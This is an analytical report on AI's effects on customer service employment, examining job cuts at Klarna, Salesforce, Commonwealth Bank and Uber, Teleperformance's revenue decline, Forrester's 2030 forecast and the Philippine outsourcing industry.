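The 2030 target implies a slower decline than a full hiring freeze would cause. With 20% annual attrition and no hiring, Klarna would fall below 2,000 employees in less than two years. To reach that level in four years, it needs to shrink by about 8% a year, so it could fill more than half of its vacancies.

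Siemiatkowski predicts that AI will become the cheap form of customer service that everybody gets, while contact with a person becomes a "VIP experience". He compares this to furniture, where factory production made people value handmade pieces more. In February 2026 he said that customer satisfaction with the agents Klarna had recruited itself was "through the roof", but CX Dive's account of the interview doesn't include how many of these agents there were. If he is right, Klarna will keep a smaller group of better-paid agents, and the outsourcers will lose more of Klarna's work to both those agents and the software.

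On November 17, 2026, Klarna opened a waitlist for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage that can find and buy products for users. The title of Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) suggests that the company also wants the assistant to handle returns, a task customers once took to outsourced agents.

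## Salesforce, Commonwealth Bank and Uber: job cuts and reversals

Klarna's AI assistant took over work from outsourced agents. Other companies have said AI let them cut jobs in their own support teams. Dukaan, an Indian company whose software lets small merchants open online shops, was one of the first to get worldwide attention for this. In July 2023 its chief executive, Suumit Shah, wrote on Twitter that a chatbot had replaced 90% of the support team. He said the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from more than two hours to about three minutes.

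Dukaan's team had fewer than 30 people, so the cut was small compared with the reaction to it. Shah was also promoting Bot9, a service for building similar chatbots, so the layoffs were a kind of advertisement. Gartner's Uma Challa probably had Dukaan in mind when complaining a few weeks later about hype over workforce reductions. The later cuts at Salesforce, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Uber affected much larger operations, and the evidence on whether AI did the work is better.

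### Salesforce: from 9,000 support staff to 5,000

Salesforce sells software for sales and customer service, including an AI assistant called Agentforce, which it put on its own help website at the start of 2025. In a podcast interview late that summer, chief executive Marc Benioff said he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". According to Mitchell (2025), *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*, the assistant had by then handled about 1.5 million conversations and people had handled about as many, with nearly identical satisfaction scores.

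The assistant probably explains only part of the reduction in jobs at Salesforce. It handled half the conversations and the company cut 44% of the jobs, but how much of the cut it explains depends on how long those conversations were. Salesforce later said that the assistant resolved 63% of them. At that rate, about 950,000 of the 1.5 million ended without a person. For those to have been the work of 4,000 people, each would have had to take about 0.9 times as long as a conversation that people handled if Salesforce made the cuts evenly over the period, or 1.3 times as long if it made most of them at the start. Questions that software can answer from a help page are usually shorter than the rest. The equal satisfaction scores have the same weakness as Klarna's.

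A Salesforce spokesperson quoted in KTVU's *Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO Marc Benioff says* said that support cases had declined and that "we no longer need to actively backfill support engineer roles". Salesforce had moved hundreds of employees into professional services, sales and customer success. Even if "hundreds" means 900, that leaves about 3,100 of the 4,000 jobs to account for, or a third of the original team of 9,000. Attrition at the rates common in contact centers could remove that many people in a year, but support engineers are probably better paid than most agents and less likely to leave. Some of the reduction may have come from layoffs, or from cutting contractors if Benioff's 9,000 included them. Salesforce's public statements don't give a breakdown.

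About a year after the launch, Salesforce reported a total of 2.6 million conversations and again said that satisfaction was roughly the same as with human agents. It was still leaving some support vacancies unfilled, but said it was adding thousands of jobs in sales and other areas. In February 2026 it cut nearly 1,000 jobs in marketing, product management, data analytics and the team behind Agentforce itself, according to Outlook Business' *Salesforce Cuts Nearly 1,000 Jobs in A Month, Rejig Hits Agentforce Team*. It had already raised its revenue forecast because of strong demand for its AI products.

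SightsIn Plus, a human resources news site, reports that Salesforce's leaders lost some confidence in language models because the models did not reliably follow complex instructions. They moved toward a "deterministic" approach, in which fixed rules govern more of what the software does. The article is a weak source, since it gives the size of the support cut as both 4,000 and nearly 4,500. A change in how the assistant works also doesn't mean that Salesforce needed its old staff back, and the company's later statements don't mention rebuilding the support team.

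Benioff also had a reason to credit Agentforce with as much of the 44% cut in Salesforce's support team as he could, because the cut would help sell the software to other companies.

### Commonwealth Bank: 45 jobs in Australia and hundreds abroad

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer phone calls. It was the first Australian bank to directly link job cuts to automation, according to Outsource Accelerator's *CBA cuts 45 jobs in Australia*. The bank promised to retrain or redeploy the people affected. The Finance Sector Union called the decision "outrageous" and accused the bank of moving jobs to India at the same time.

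The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The union said calls were rising, the bank was offering agents overtime, and team leaders were having to answer phones. The union took the case to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologized, withdrew the cuts and admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the 45 jobs. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* also reports that calls increased after the rollout.

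Even the bank's figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week would not have justified cutting 45 jobs. If an agent spends about 23 hours a week on calls, 45 agents provide a little over 1,000 hours, or about half an hour for each of those calls. That is very long for the simple requests the bot was meant to take. At ten minutes a call, 2,000 fewer calls would free about 15 agents.

A year later, Bloomberg reported a much larger cut, citing people familiar with the work. According to Brunskill's summary, *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI*, hundreds of overseas workers who supported the bank's chat service had lost their jobs as the bank built AI into it. Many worked near Johannesburg for Nutun, a South African outsourcer. Current and former Nutun employees said that AI was doing a growing share of their work and that the bank had scaled back its contract.

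One of Bloomberg's sources estimated that the changes save the bank tens of millions of dollars a year. A saving of $20 million, the low end of that estimate, would be $20,000 a job for 1,000 jobs or $67,000 a job for 300. An offshore agent is unlikely to cost $67,000 a year, so either the number of jobs was in the high hundreds or the savings include other things.

Rachel Round, a general manager at the bank, said that about 85% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were resolved within the messaging channel. The automated share is probably lower, because this figure excludes customers who phoned and may include chats that a human agent finished in the same window. Still, the account is more believable than the one from 2025, because the workers who lost out describe the same change as the bank's managers.

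The bank told Bloomberg that it had added more than 140 jobs at its Australian call centers in the previous six months. Software may have taken over the simple chats that the bank used to send abroad, while harder problems went to agents at home. The bank may also have wanted to avoid a second fight with the union. Overall, it still had fewer people answering its customers, even though its Australian staff had grown.

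### Uber: 10% of the customer service team

On July 22, 2026, Uber cut 10% of the jobs in community operations, the team that supports its riders, drivers and other users. A spokesperson said the aim was to "simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration, and continue to embrace AI". According to The Next Web's *Uber cuts 10% of customer-service jobs* (2026), it was the first time the company had tied layoffs directly to AI. Uber does not disclose the team's size, so the number of jobs cut is unknown. Remote workers who kept their jobs had to move to an office, and some probably left instead.

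Megha Yethadka, the vice-president in charge, explained the cuts in an internal memo obtained by Bloomberg, writing that the team had "made some strides" with AI but had become "too complex and siloed" to get the full benefit, and that "we cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes". By this account, the cuts were meant to prepare for automation that had mostly not happened yet. CX Today, a trade site, read the memo the same way and described the cuts as a restructuring to prepare the support operation for AI.

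Bloomberg reported that Uber pushes users to submit requests through its app, where an AI chatbot responds. Uber has not published the share of requests it automates or an estimate, like Klarna's, of the chatbot's work in full-time equivalents, so that work cannot be compared with the jobs lost.

Uber's other layoffs that summer suggest that it would have cut some of these jobs without AI. In June it cut 23% of its human resources division. The executive in charge used almost the same language, writing that parts of the organization had become "too complex and fragmented". But a spokesperson said those cuts were unrelated to AI, according to The Next Web's *Uber cuts nearly a quarter of its HR division*. On September 2 Uber announced that it would cut 10% of its workforce, which had been about 36,600 at the end of June. Chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said the company was removing layers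 of management and simplifying teams, and Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026) notes that he did not cite AI.

The customer service team therefore lost the same share of its jobs in July as the whole company would lose in September. If AI had been the main cause, the team that uses it most would probably have shrunk faster than the rest of the company.

### AI as a cause and as an explanation

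| Cut | Jobs | Evidence that AI did the work | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, 2025 | About 4,000 of 9,000 | Assistant took half of conversations and resolved 63% | Hundreds moved to other jobs; some vacancies left open |
| Commonwealth Bank in Australia, July 2025 | 45 | Bank said calls fell; union said they rose | Bank withdrew the cuts in August 2025 |
| Commonwealth Bank abroad, reported July 2026 | Hundreds | Nutun workers said AI was taking over chats | Bank scaled back Nutun's contract |
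| Uber, July 2026 | 10% of the team | In-app chatbot, no published figures | Company-wide 10% cut in September |

AI probably caused most of the job losses among Commonwealth Bank's offshore workers and a substantial part of the job cuts at Salesforce. At Uber, AI looks more like an explanation for cuts that management wanted for several reasons.

The 45 Australian job cuts were different because the bank seems to have made them in the belief that the bot had reduced calls. It would not have made the cuts without AI, but the software had not done the work. Uber's case is partly similar, because Yethadka's memo planned around what AI would be able to do later. If a company cuts jobs because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong, it has to hire again or give customers worse service.

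Using AI as a pretext for layoffs is usually called "AI washing". Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, a January 2026 release, defines it as attributing financially motivated cuts to AI that a company plans to use in the future. Forrester found that many companies announcing such layoffs had no mature, tested software ready to do the work. Forrester analyst Kate Leggett told CX Today that companies may be using AI to shift spending from headcount to infrastructure. Gartner's Potosky had made a similar point about companies cutting agents to fund AI.

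Executives have an incentive to attribute job cuts to AI. Bloomberg describes pressure on them to show that they are embracing the technology, and a cut for the sake of AI sounds more like a plan for growth than a cut to save money. By July 2026 the payments company Block and the software companies Oracle and Monday.com had all given AI as a reason for layoffs. Such announcements do not always raise a company's share price, and Uber's barely moved after the July news.

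But companies also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Nicastro's *AI Will Eliminate Nearly Half of All Customer Service Jobs by 2030* describes how the American telecom company Verizon cut more than 13,000 of its roughly 100,000 employees in November 2025 and at first said that AI was not the reason. A former employee said that some teams had spent over a year training AI troubleshooting systems before losing their jobs. In 2026, chief executive Dan Schulman told Bloomberg that AI would take over a large percentage of Verizon's customer service and that the change was already under way. One former employee's account can't show how many of the 13,000 jobs AI replaced, but Verizon's initial denial was at least incomplete.

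Insiders revealed Commonwealth Bank's offshore cuts, while the 45 job cuts that the bank had publicly linked to AI were the ones where the software had failed. Lists of layoffs that companies attribute to AI can therefore overstate its effect and miss some of it in the same year.

Forrester also predicted that companies would quietly reverse more than half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. Of the cuts in the table, only Commonwealth Bank's 45 job cuts have been reversed. The bank did so publicly, under pressure from a union that could check the bank's claim against its members' daily work. Klarna recruited freelancers, but this was a smaller change than the headlines suggested. Four cuts are too few to test the prediction, and quiet reversals would be hard to find.

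### Bloomberg's survey of July 2026

Bloomberg's report on the offshore workers was part of a wider survey of the industry, published on July 28, 2026. Slashdot's *'AI's Decimation of Call Center Jobs Has Begun'* quotes it at length. Besides Commonwealth Bank and Uber, the survey covers Microsoft and the hotel chain Hyatt, and Bloomberg estimates that some companies' cuts total thousands of workers. Salespeople at several technology companies told Bloomberg that they routinely pitch their AI tools as a way to lower labor costs.

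Microsoft is the largest case. A person familiar with its operations said that its customer service workforce, including contractors, had fallen from about 50,000 to 40,000 "in recent years". Judson Althoff, who runs sales and service there, said in April that AI was saving about $750 million a year in customer service costs. If all of that came from the 10,000 jobs, each would have cost $75,000 a year, which is high for a workforce that includes contractors. Some of the savings probably come from faster work by the remaining agents or from avoided hiring. The 20% decline would meet the low end of Gartner's forecast only if it all happened after 2023, and the source did not give a starting date. Microsoft also sells this technology, so Althoff has the same incentive as Benioff.

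Hyatt dismissed 30% of its in-house support staff for the Americas in 2025. It has been automating requests such as reservation changes and receipts, according to Outlook Business. But some of the work may have gone to an outsourcer.

Bloomberg picked companies where something had happened, so its examples can't show how common such cuts are. Gartner's survey from the same summer, in which 21% of service leaders had cut agents because of AI, is a better guide. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, which uses headcounts estimated from workforce data, puts worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment grew year over year in every quarter from 2009 until two years ago and has fallen in all eight quarters since. Applied to Gartner's estimate of 17 million agents, a 5.3% fall is about 900,000 jobs. The companies Bloomberg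 named account for a small part of that, so most of the decline must have happened at companies that weren't in the news.

### Forrester's forecast for 2030

Bloomberg's article also cites Leggett's estimate that AI will affect almost half of customer service jobs by 2030. The original forecast, in Forrester's *AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways*, was that AI "will cause 49% of current customer service jobs to disappear" by then. Sean Mitchell (2026) reported the forecast on May 20, 2026, in *AI to wipe out 49% of customer service jobs by 2030*. Bloomberg's version is a much weaker claim, because an affected job may still exist.

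Forrester did not derive the number from a count of jobs already lost. It built models of contact centers, with assumptions about staffing ratios and about the containment rate, which is the industry's term for roughly the automated share. Nicastro gives the figures for a large center that serves consumers:

| | Today | In two years | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 | 600 | 200 |
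| Supervisors and managers | 100 | 67 | 40 |
| All staff, including new roles | 1,191 | 880 | 504 |

The five-year column uses a containment rate of 80% and also reduces the number of agents by 80%. This assumes that contact volume stays constant and that the contacts left for people take no longer than the average contact does today. In practice, centers automate the easy contacts first. If the automated contacts had taken half as long as the rest, they would account for only two thirds of the work, and the center would need about 333 agents, not 200. Total staff would then fall by 47% instead of 58%. Growth in contacts would reduce the cut further.

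The model also adds jobs, and by the fifth year the center employs 100 subject experts, 75 relationship managers, and a few dozen people who build and check the AI. For centers that serve other businesses, Forrester assumes 70% containment and much smaller reductions, because their cases take longer and have more exceptions. Forrester doesn't explain in its summary how it got from these models to 49% for the whole occupation.

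Forrester supports the assumption with examples of companies that already automate a great deal. AI resolves 90% of inquiries from travelers at Heathrow Airport, 80% at the technology company TeamSystem and 68% at Rocket Money, a personal finance app. It is "involved in" 96% of inquiries at Anthropic, a figure that may include many that a person finished. Anthropic is also an AI developer, which makes its customer service especially atypical. The examples show that high rates are possible, but not that a typical insurer or bank can reach them in five years.

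Leggett had been more cautious six months earlier. In November 2025 she wrote that AI would not transform customer service in 2026, according to Forrester's *Customer Service Solutions*. The January 2026 forecast was that AI and automation would eliminate 6% of American jobs, or 10.4 million, by 2030, and its headline called fears of a job apocalypse overstated. Both can be reconciled with the 49%, since the first covers a single year and the second covers the whole economy. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* adds that 38% of the jobs lost to generative AI will be in office and administrative work. Even if that share applied to all 10.4 million, it would be about 4 million jobs. Half of America's 2.67 million customer service representatives is 1.3 million, so that one occupation would have to account for at least a third of the office and administrative losses.

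The same article warns that estimates of job losses are "all over the place" and that many contact centers will not reach the projected rates of automation, which drive the staffing model. Some handle requests where a mistake could be dangerous or expensive, and others lack the written knowledge or the connections to internal systems that the software needs. However, Forrester notes that US job postings for customer service are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall are above it, and that pay in the occupation has stagnated since May 2025.

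Losing 49% of jobs in four years requires a decline of about 15% a year. The official US count fell by 4.8% in the year to May 2025, and at that pace the loss by 2030 would be 18%. Attrition is high enough to allow the faster decline, since Forrester puts it at 60% a year. The two-year model can be checked sooner because it projects that large consumer contact centers will employ 40% fewer agents by 2028.

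## Reassurances that AI would help agents, not replace them: commentators and Teleperformance

In the spring of 2023, months before Gartner forecast job cuts, several well-known commentators argued that AI would do little harm to employment. The economist Paul Krugman and *The Economist* expected it to spread slowly, and the investor Marc Andreessen said it could not raise unemployment. Executives at outsourcers made a narrower promise, that AI would help agents more often than it replaced them. Teleperformance, the largest outsourcer, reports its revenue every quarter, so its promise is easier to check than most.

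The commentators were writing about whole economies. Customer service representatives hold less than 2% of American jobs, so even if they all lost their jobs, the commentators could still be right. Testing the arguments on contact centers requires working out what each one implies for agents.

### Krugman and The Economist: AI would spread slowly

Krugman made his case in a *New York Times* column on March 31, 2023, which other newspapers reprinted, including the Oman Observer as *AI may change everything, but probably not too quickly* (2023). He compared AI to the electrification of factories. Electric motors were widely available in the 1890s, but factories were still cramped, multistory buildings laid out to suit a single steam engine in the basement. The big productivity gains came only after the First World War, when manufacturers had learned to build sprawling one-story plants in which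 every machine had its own motor. Computers also took decades to bring large productivity gains.

He concluded that "ChatGPT and whatever follows are probably an economic story for the 2030s". Business Insider (2023) quotes a more specific claim from the column, that language models "in their current form" probably shouldn't have a large effect on economic projections for the next decade.

The argument is good because it doesn't depend on how capable the models are. A company can buy an excellent AI assistant and still have customer records scattered across old databases, the contact center's equivalent of a factory designed for steam. But some contact centers had little to rebuild, because chats already arrive as text and a company that uses an outsourcer can reduce the work it sends out by changing a contract. Klarna's assistant handled two thirds of the company's chats in its first month.

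Krugman's argument implies that agents would not lose many jobs to AI before the 2030s. That held up to 2025, when only a fifth of the service leaders in Gartner's survey had cut agents because of AI. It was still true of the average company in 2026, although Commonwealth Bank's offshore chat workers had lost their jobs much sooner than his argument implied. Krugman also limited his claim to models "in their current form", and companies now use much better ones. In June, Krugman (2026) wrote in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* that "nobody knows how it will affect the economy". In 2023 he had also said that nobody knew how large the effect would be, but he was more confident about its timing.

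The Economist's *Your job is (probably) safe from artificial intelligence* (May 7, 2023) used an example closer to contact centers. The automatic telephone exchange was invented in 1892, but the Bell System did not install its first fully automated office until 1921. The number of American telephone operators kept growing until the middle of the 20th century, when it peaked at around 350,000, and the job did not mostly disappear until the 1980s. The Economist expected AI's effects to take much less than 90 years, but doubted that the US would soon lose 15% of its jobs, its own rough estimate of the losses if AI eliminated jobs in proportion to the tasks it could automate.

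Operator jobs were slow to start declining, but after the peak the decline took roughly thirty years, which is not especially slow. The official count of US customer service representatives fell by 4.8% in its latest year, and thirty years at that rate would eliminate 77% of the jobs. Contact centers may already have gone through their slow start, since phone menus and websites spread while the number of agents was still rising.

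The claim about 15% of all jobs has been right so far. The blogger jsr6720 quotes a later check by *The Economist*, which found that the share of Americans in white-collar work had risen very slightly over the previous year. White-collar work includes back-office support, finance and sales, so the category is too broad to show what happened to agents.

### Andreessen: AI would not cause unemployment

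Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (March 2023) that AI could not raise overall unemployment because it was "already illegal for most of the economy". He wrote that technology keeps pushing prices down in lightly regulated industries, such as consumer electronics, while prices rise in heavily regulated ones, such as health care, education and housing, where licensing rules and protected incumbents keep new technology out. As a result, he reasoned, the heavily regulated industries make up a growing share of the economy.

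This argument works even if AI can do nearly every job, because it relies on rules that stop employers from using AI. *The Economist* adopted part of it, noting that London's Underground still pays train drivers close to twice the national median although the technology to replace them has existed for decades.

Andreessen's argument, however, offers agents little reassurance. He wrote that technology "whips through" less regulated industries, and outsourced customer service is one of them. In October 2025 he told an audience that if AI does replace workers on a large scale, "the price of business services will collapse", according to Fortune (2025). He meant this as good news for consumers, but wages make up most of the price of a customer service contract, so such a collapse would hurt the people who earn them.

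Working for a regulated company doesn't protect agents much. Commonwealth Bank needs a license to operate, but no regulator stopped it from automating its chats. Similarly, a hospital can automate its appointment line even if it can't replace its doctors.

Overall unemployment has not disproved Andreessen's claim in either period, and the 2026 update of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll study is titled *No Widespread Displacement*. But this doesn't show that regulation protected the jobs, because the result would be the same if AI had spread slowly for the reasons Krugman gave.

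Other writers were as confident that spring. Lee (2023) argued in *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment* that software "didn't eat the world and AI won't either". The subtitle of Benanav's (2023) *The revolution will not be brought to you by ChatGPT* was "Robots never took your job, and neither will chatbots." Taken literally, Benanav's claim is the only one of these that a single contact center could refute, and the workers at Nutun, Commonwealth Bank's South African outsourcer, would say that theirs did.

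### Teleperformance's promise in 2023

Daniel Julien founded Teleperformance in France almost 50 years ago and was still its chairman and chief executive in 2023. The company had more than 410,000 employees and €8.2 billion in revenue. It had more to lose than any other outsourcer if AI replaced agents.

Julien told shareholders in a letter (Teleperformance, 2023) that companies like his "thrive with advancements in technology", and that bots and AI had contributed to ten years of growth. He expected ChatGPT to contribute to growth too. In a newspaper article that June, Julien (2023) wrote that the demand for human connection had "never been stronger".

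On June 20, 2023, Teleperformance (2023) launched TP GenAI, a set of tools that ran on OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and committed to spending $185 million with Microsoft. The company said its first pilots had cut call handling time by up to 25% and email response times by 20%. Julien said the tools would automate simple tasks and let employees "focus on what matters most".

These tools mostly helped agents, but they could still reduce the number of jobs. If calls became 25% shorter and volume stayed constant, a center would need 25% fewer agents, the middle of Gartner's forecast. Since the 25% was an "up to" figure, most pilots probably saved less.

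Shorter calls can also reduce an outsourcer's revenue. Bhupender Singh, then Julien's deputy, later explained that most contracts in the industry pay for inputs, largely agents' time, so technology that raises productivity lowers revenue in the near term. He expected the company to make up for this with higher margins and new kinds of work. Teleperformance's promise therefore depended on winning new business faster than its tools reduced existing business.

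### The defense after Klarna's announcement

Klarna was a Teleperformance client, according to *Les centres d'appels face au vertige de l'IA* (Pinaud, 2024), an article in *Le Monde*. Teleperformance's shares fell sharply on February 28, 2024, the day after Klarna announced that its assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. *Teleperformance shares tumble on AI disruption worries* (2024) cites a Reuters report in which two traders and an analyst linked the fall to Klarna. The shares lost 35% within a week, and Pinaud reports that they lost two thirds of their value over a year and a half.

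Julien responded at the company's results presentation in early March. According to Teleperformance's *Q4 FY2023 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), he called AI "the elephant in the room" and then "mostly an enhancer" of human employees. He said AI replaced people in a minority of cases, typically simple factual requests such as a customer asking for an account balance. Most customers who contact a company are frustrated about something, and he thought helping them takes common sense and empathy.

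He also said that Teleperformance already had 25,000 bots, which did the work of about 150,000 people, and he called this replacement. The company had more than 500,000 employees by then, so by his figures software was doing about 23% of the combined work. Some of the requests the bots handled might never have reached an agent, as with Klarna's easiest chats, and Julien did not explain how he arrived at the 150,000 figure.

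The history of these bots is the best evidence for his position. Teleperformance had been deploying them since the 2000s, and Pinaud reports that its revenue and its headcount had both quadrupled in thirteen years. Singh gave investors the figures behind this growth:

| | 2012 to 2018 | 2018 to 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New business | 14% to 15% | 16% to 17% | 13% |
| Revenue lost, mainly to automation and offshoring | 5% to 7% | 7% to 8% | About 8% |
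| Like-for-like growth | 7% to 9% | 9% to 12% | About 5% |

Teleperformance had been losing about a twelfth of its revenue each year and replacing it with other revenue. Singh said the loss in 2023 came more from clients moving work to cheaper countries than from automation, which had not sped up much. Chat, the kind of work Klarna had automated, was only about 5% of the business. He also thought Teleperformance had already automated the easiest requests, so the remaining work would be harder to automate. That is a reason to expect less disruption than at a company like Klarna, whose self-service had been weak.

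Investors still wanted to know whether the business could shrink. Ben Wild, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, said that one of Teleperformance's peers had talked of 30% to 40% of the industry's volumes being at risk from automation. When asked whether his company was at risk of "de-growth", Julien said "we don't think so". Revenue figures could prove this claim wrong, unlike the claim "mostly an enhancer".

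Julien also said that eight of Teleperformance's ten largest clients were digital companies from Silicon Valley or China. He reasoned that the leaders in AI would not still be hiring Teleperformance if they believed AI would replace it. But a client can keep hiring Teleperformance while it builds software to replace the agents.

Outsource Accelerator's *AI triggers Teleperformance stock slump* reports that the company aimed around this time to automate 20% to 30% of its call volume over three years, or by about early 2027. That is 7% to 11% a year, while automation had cost Teleperformance less than 4% of its revenue in 2023, since it was the smaller part of the 8%. The target might therefore mean automating at least twice as fast as before. It might also mean no speedup, because simple calls are short. If a fifth of the calls made up only 8% of the work, automating them over three years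 could be slower than the 2023 pace.

### Slower growth before 2025

Teleperformance's growth fell every year after 2022, and the company repeatedly overestimated it. The figures below are like-for-like, so they leave out acquisitions and changes in exchange rates. The 2022 and 2023 figures also leave out temporary contracts for government Covid hotlines.

| Period | Revenue growth | The company's forecast |
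|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.5% | |
| 2023 | 5.1% | 8% to 10% in April, 6% to 8% in July |
| First half of 2024 | 1.7% | 2% to 4% for the year |
| First quarter of 2026 | −2.2% | 0% to 2% for the year |
| Second quarter of 2026 | −1.2% | 0% to 2% for the year |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −1.2% | −1.5% to −2.5% for the year, from November 5 |

The 2022 figure is from Teleperformance (2023) and the early 2024 figure is from Teleperformance (2024). The 2024 figure includes Majorel, a mostly European competitor that Teleperformance bought in late 2023. Majorel's business was slowing faster, and Singh said that without it Teleperformance would still grow by more than 5% in 2024. The purchase probably also explains most of the increase in headcount, from 410,000 to more than 500,000.

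The industry's slowdown in 2023 began too early for AI to be the main cause. Wei (2023), in *Pure-play BPOs charted steady growth in Q1 2023*, compared seven large outsourcers and found that their average growth had dropped from 15% in early 2022 to 5% a year later, when ChatGPT was only a few months old. Concentrix, Teleperformance's main American competitor, grew by 7% in the first quarter of 2023.

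When Singh cut the forecast in July 2023, he gave investors other reasons. In the transcript on Alpha Spread's *Teleperformance Reports Robust H1 2023*, he described large falls in volume from online shops, whose sales had soared during the pandemic, and from telecom companies that were launching fewer products. Clients in the US were also taking longer to sign contracts. Julien later said that in 2023 people went out to restaurants again and had less reason to contact companies.

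Offshoring reduced revenue as well, because an hour of work costs a client less in India than in the US. Teleperformance's business in India grew by 17% in 2023, while its revenue from the US market was flat. A job that moves to India lowers the company's revenue but not its headcount, so the number of agents probably held up better than revenue suggests. Agents in richer countries still lose the jobs that move. Franck Hermann, a French trade union official, told Pinaud that earlier technologies had not eliminated the occupation but had accelerated offshoring. Work done in France fell from 68% of the French industry's revenue in 2015 to 48% in 2022.

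Exchange-rate changes reduced the company's reported 2023 revenue by about €350 million, but they can't explain the slowdown in the table because like-for-like figures exclude them.

Julien's description of AI as mostly an enhancer was therefore believable at the time. The company had 250 generative AI projects in March 2024, but Singh said only "tens" were in live use. Investors still had reason to worry. In June 2023, Morgan Stanley analysts estimated that an interaction could cost $5 with a human agent and 50 cents with AI. They calculated that even a 10% to 20% drop in prices due to AI would halve the industry's revenue growth over five years. Teleperformance's growth more than halved in one year, mostly for other reasons, and kept falling.

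### The 2026 downturn

As late as October 2025, Fortune (2025) described a principle at the company, now called TP, that technology cannot replace person-to-person interaction. Jorge Amar has since become chief executive. On November 5, 2026, the company cut its forecast for the year from flat or slightly growing revenue to a decline of 1.5% to 2.5%. It blamed a worse market than it had expected and a faster decline in "Trust & Safety", its name for content moderation, according to *Après un été délicat, TP anticipe désormais un recul de ses ventes* (2026), an article on the French stock market site ABC Bourse.

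ABC Bourse's *TP avertit sur son chiffre d'affaires de 2026, l'action s'effondre* (2026) reported that the shares were down 19% the next morning, and they closed about 15% lower. The forecast is weaker than the first three quarters suggest. If all four quarters are about the same size, revenue in the last one would have to fall 1.4% to 5.4% for the year to end within the new range.

Content moderators review posts and videos for social media companies. They are not agents, because they don't answer customers, but their work accounts for the whole decline. ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance) : une croissance de 2 %* (2026) reports that revenue without content moderation grew by 2% in the third quarter, and attributes the division's fall to faster automation. In early 2024 content moderation brought in a little over €700 million, or about 7% of revenue. If it still had that share a year ago,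 it must have shrunk by about 44% since then to turn 2% growth into a 1.2% decline, or by about 21% if its share had doubled.

Julien had used content moderation as one example of why AI was no threat. In March 2024 he said that the platforms' own AI already handled 98% of offensive material, that his company handled only the remaining 2%, and that this remainder was growing every year. In mid-2023 the company's content moderation division had been growing almost twice as fast as the company average.

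Staffing depends on the share of work that software leaves to people, so a business whose staff handle only the last 2% is fragile. If AI's share rises from 98% to 99%, the human work halves unless total volume doubles. At a contact center where AI finishes 20% of contacts, one more percentage point removes only about 1% of the remaining work. Teleperformance's customer service is much closer to the second case, so its agents are unlikely to see such a sudden drop in work soon. But if automation there ever reaches the level seen in content moderation, small improvements in the software will have large effects on jobs.

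ABC Bourse credits the 2% growth in the rest of the business partly to back-office work and to services for banks and insurers, and says that standardized services are under increasing pressure, so the figure doesn't show that customer service is growing. The company's other division, Specialized Services, grew by 17% in the first half of 2023 but, judging by the latest figures, has probably shrunk slightly over the past year. It includes LanguageLine, an interpreting service that Julien liked to cite as having defied predictions. He explained that US rules require hospitals, courts and the police to serve people in their own language. As he described them, the rules don't require a human interpreter, so they may not protect interpreters from software.

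Singh's accounting method gives a rough idea of how much has changed since 2023. If new business were still growing at the 11% he expected for 2024, the company would now be losing about 12% of its revenue a year, up from 8% in 2023, which would mean that automation or offshoring has sped up. If it were still losing only 8%, new business would have dropped to about 7%, which would mean that clients are buying less, perhaps because they are waiting to see what AI can do.

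Teleperformance has deployed a lot more AI over the same period. It had 300 AI projects in mid-2024 and about 1,400 by September 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. More than 35% of clients use at least one of its AI products. In March 2024, Julien said that 600 of 1,500 clients, or 40%, used some element of its AI, but he was probably counting older software too, so the share may not have fallen.

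Concentrix's troubles suggest that the problem is not specific to Teleperformance. When Concentrix lowered its outlook at the end of September 2026, both companies' shares fell, which shows how closely investors link the two (BFM Bourse, *Teleperformance chute de -13% après les résultats de Concentrix*). The cause could still be weak demand, clients taking work back in-house, or AI, and neither company's lowered forecast distinguishes among these causes.

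Julien's claim that Teleperformance was not at risk of shrinking held for less than two years. His broader claim, that AI helps agents more often than it replaces them, may still be true of the company's customer service. Most of its clients have not yet bought its AI products, and the work that automation demonstrably took away was moderation. But the difference between helping and replacing matters less to agents than it did in 2023. AI tools that help agents finish calls faster reduce the hours clients pay for, and Teleperformance no longer wins enough new work to make up for what it loses.

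## The Philippines: an outsourcing industry's forecast for 2028

Much of the customer service that American companies send abroad goes to the Philippines. The country's outsourcing industry set job targets for 2028 two months before ChatGPT came out and lowered them in July 2026. Commentators have used its figures to argue both that AI is replacing agents and that it isn't.

### Why the Philippines is a test case

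The Philippines overtook India as the largest employer of call center workers about 15 years ago, according to *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026). A World Bank report covered by Manila Bulletin (2025) says that about three quarters of the country's contact center clients are in the US, where many companies adopted AI early. American companies chose the Philippines for its large supply of English-speaking graduates, about 850,000 a year from all courses, and for savings of more than 70% compared with the US and Europe, according to figures in IBPAP's *The Big PH IT-BPM Leap*, the industry's 2022 plan for growth up to 2028.

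In *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, International Monetary Fund researchers Cucio and Hennig (2025) also expected the industry to be vulnerable. They estimated that about a third of Filipino workers are highly exposed to AI, but that AI is more likely to help than replace around 60% of those workers. Outsourcing had the highest proportion of jobs at risk of displacement of any sector.

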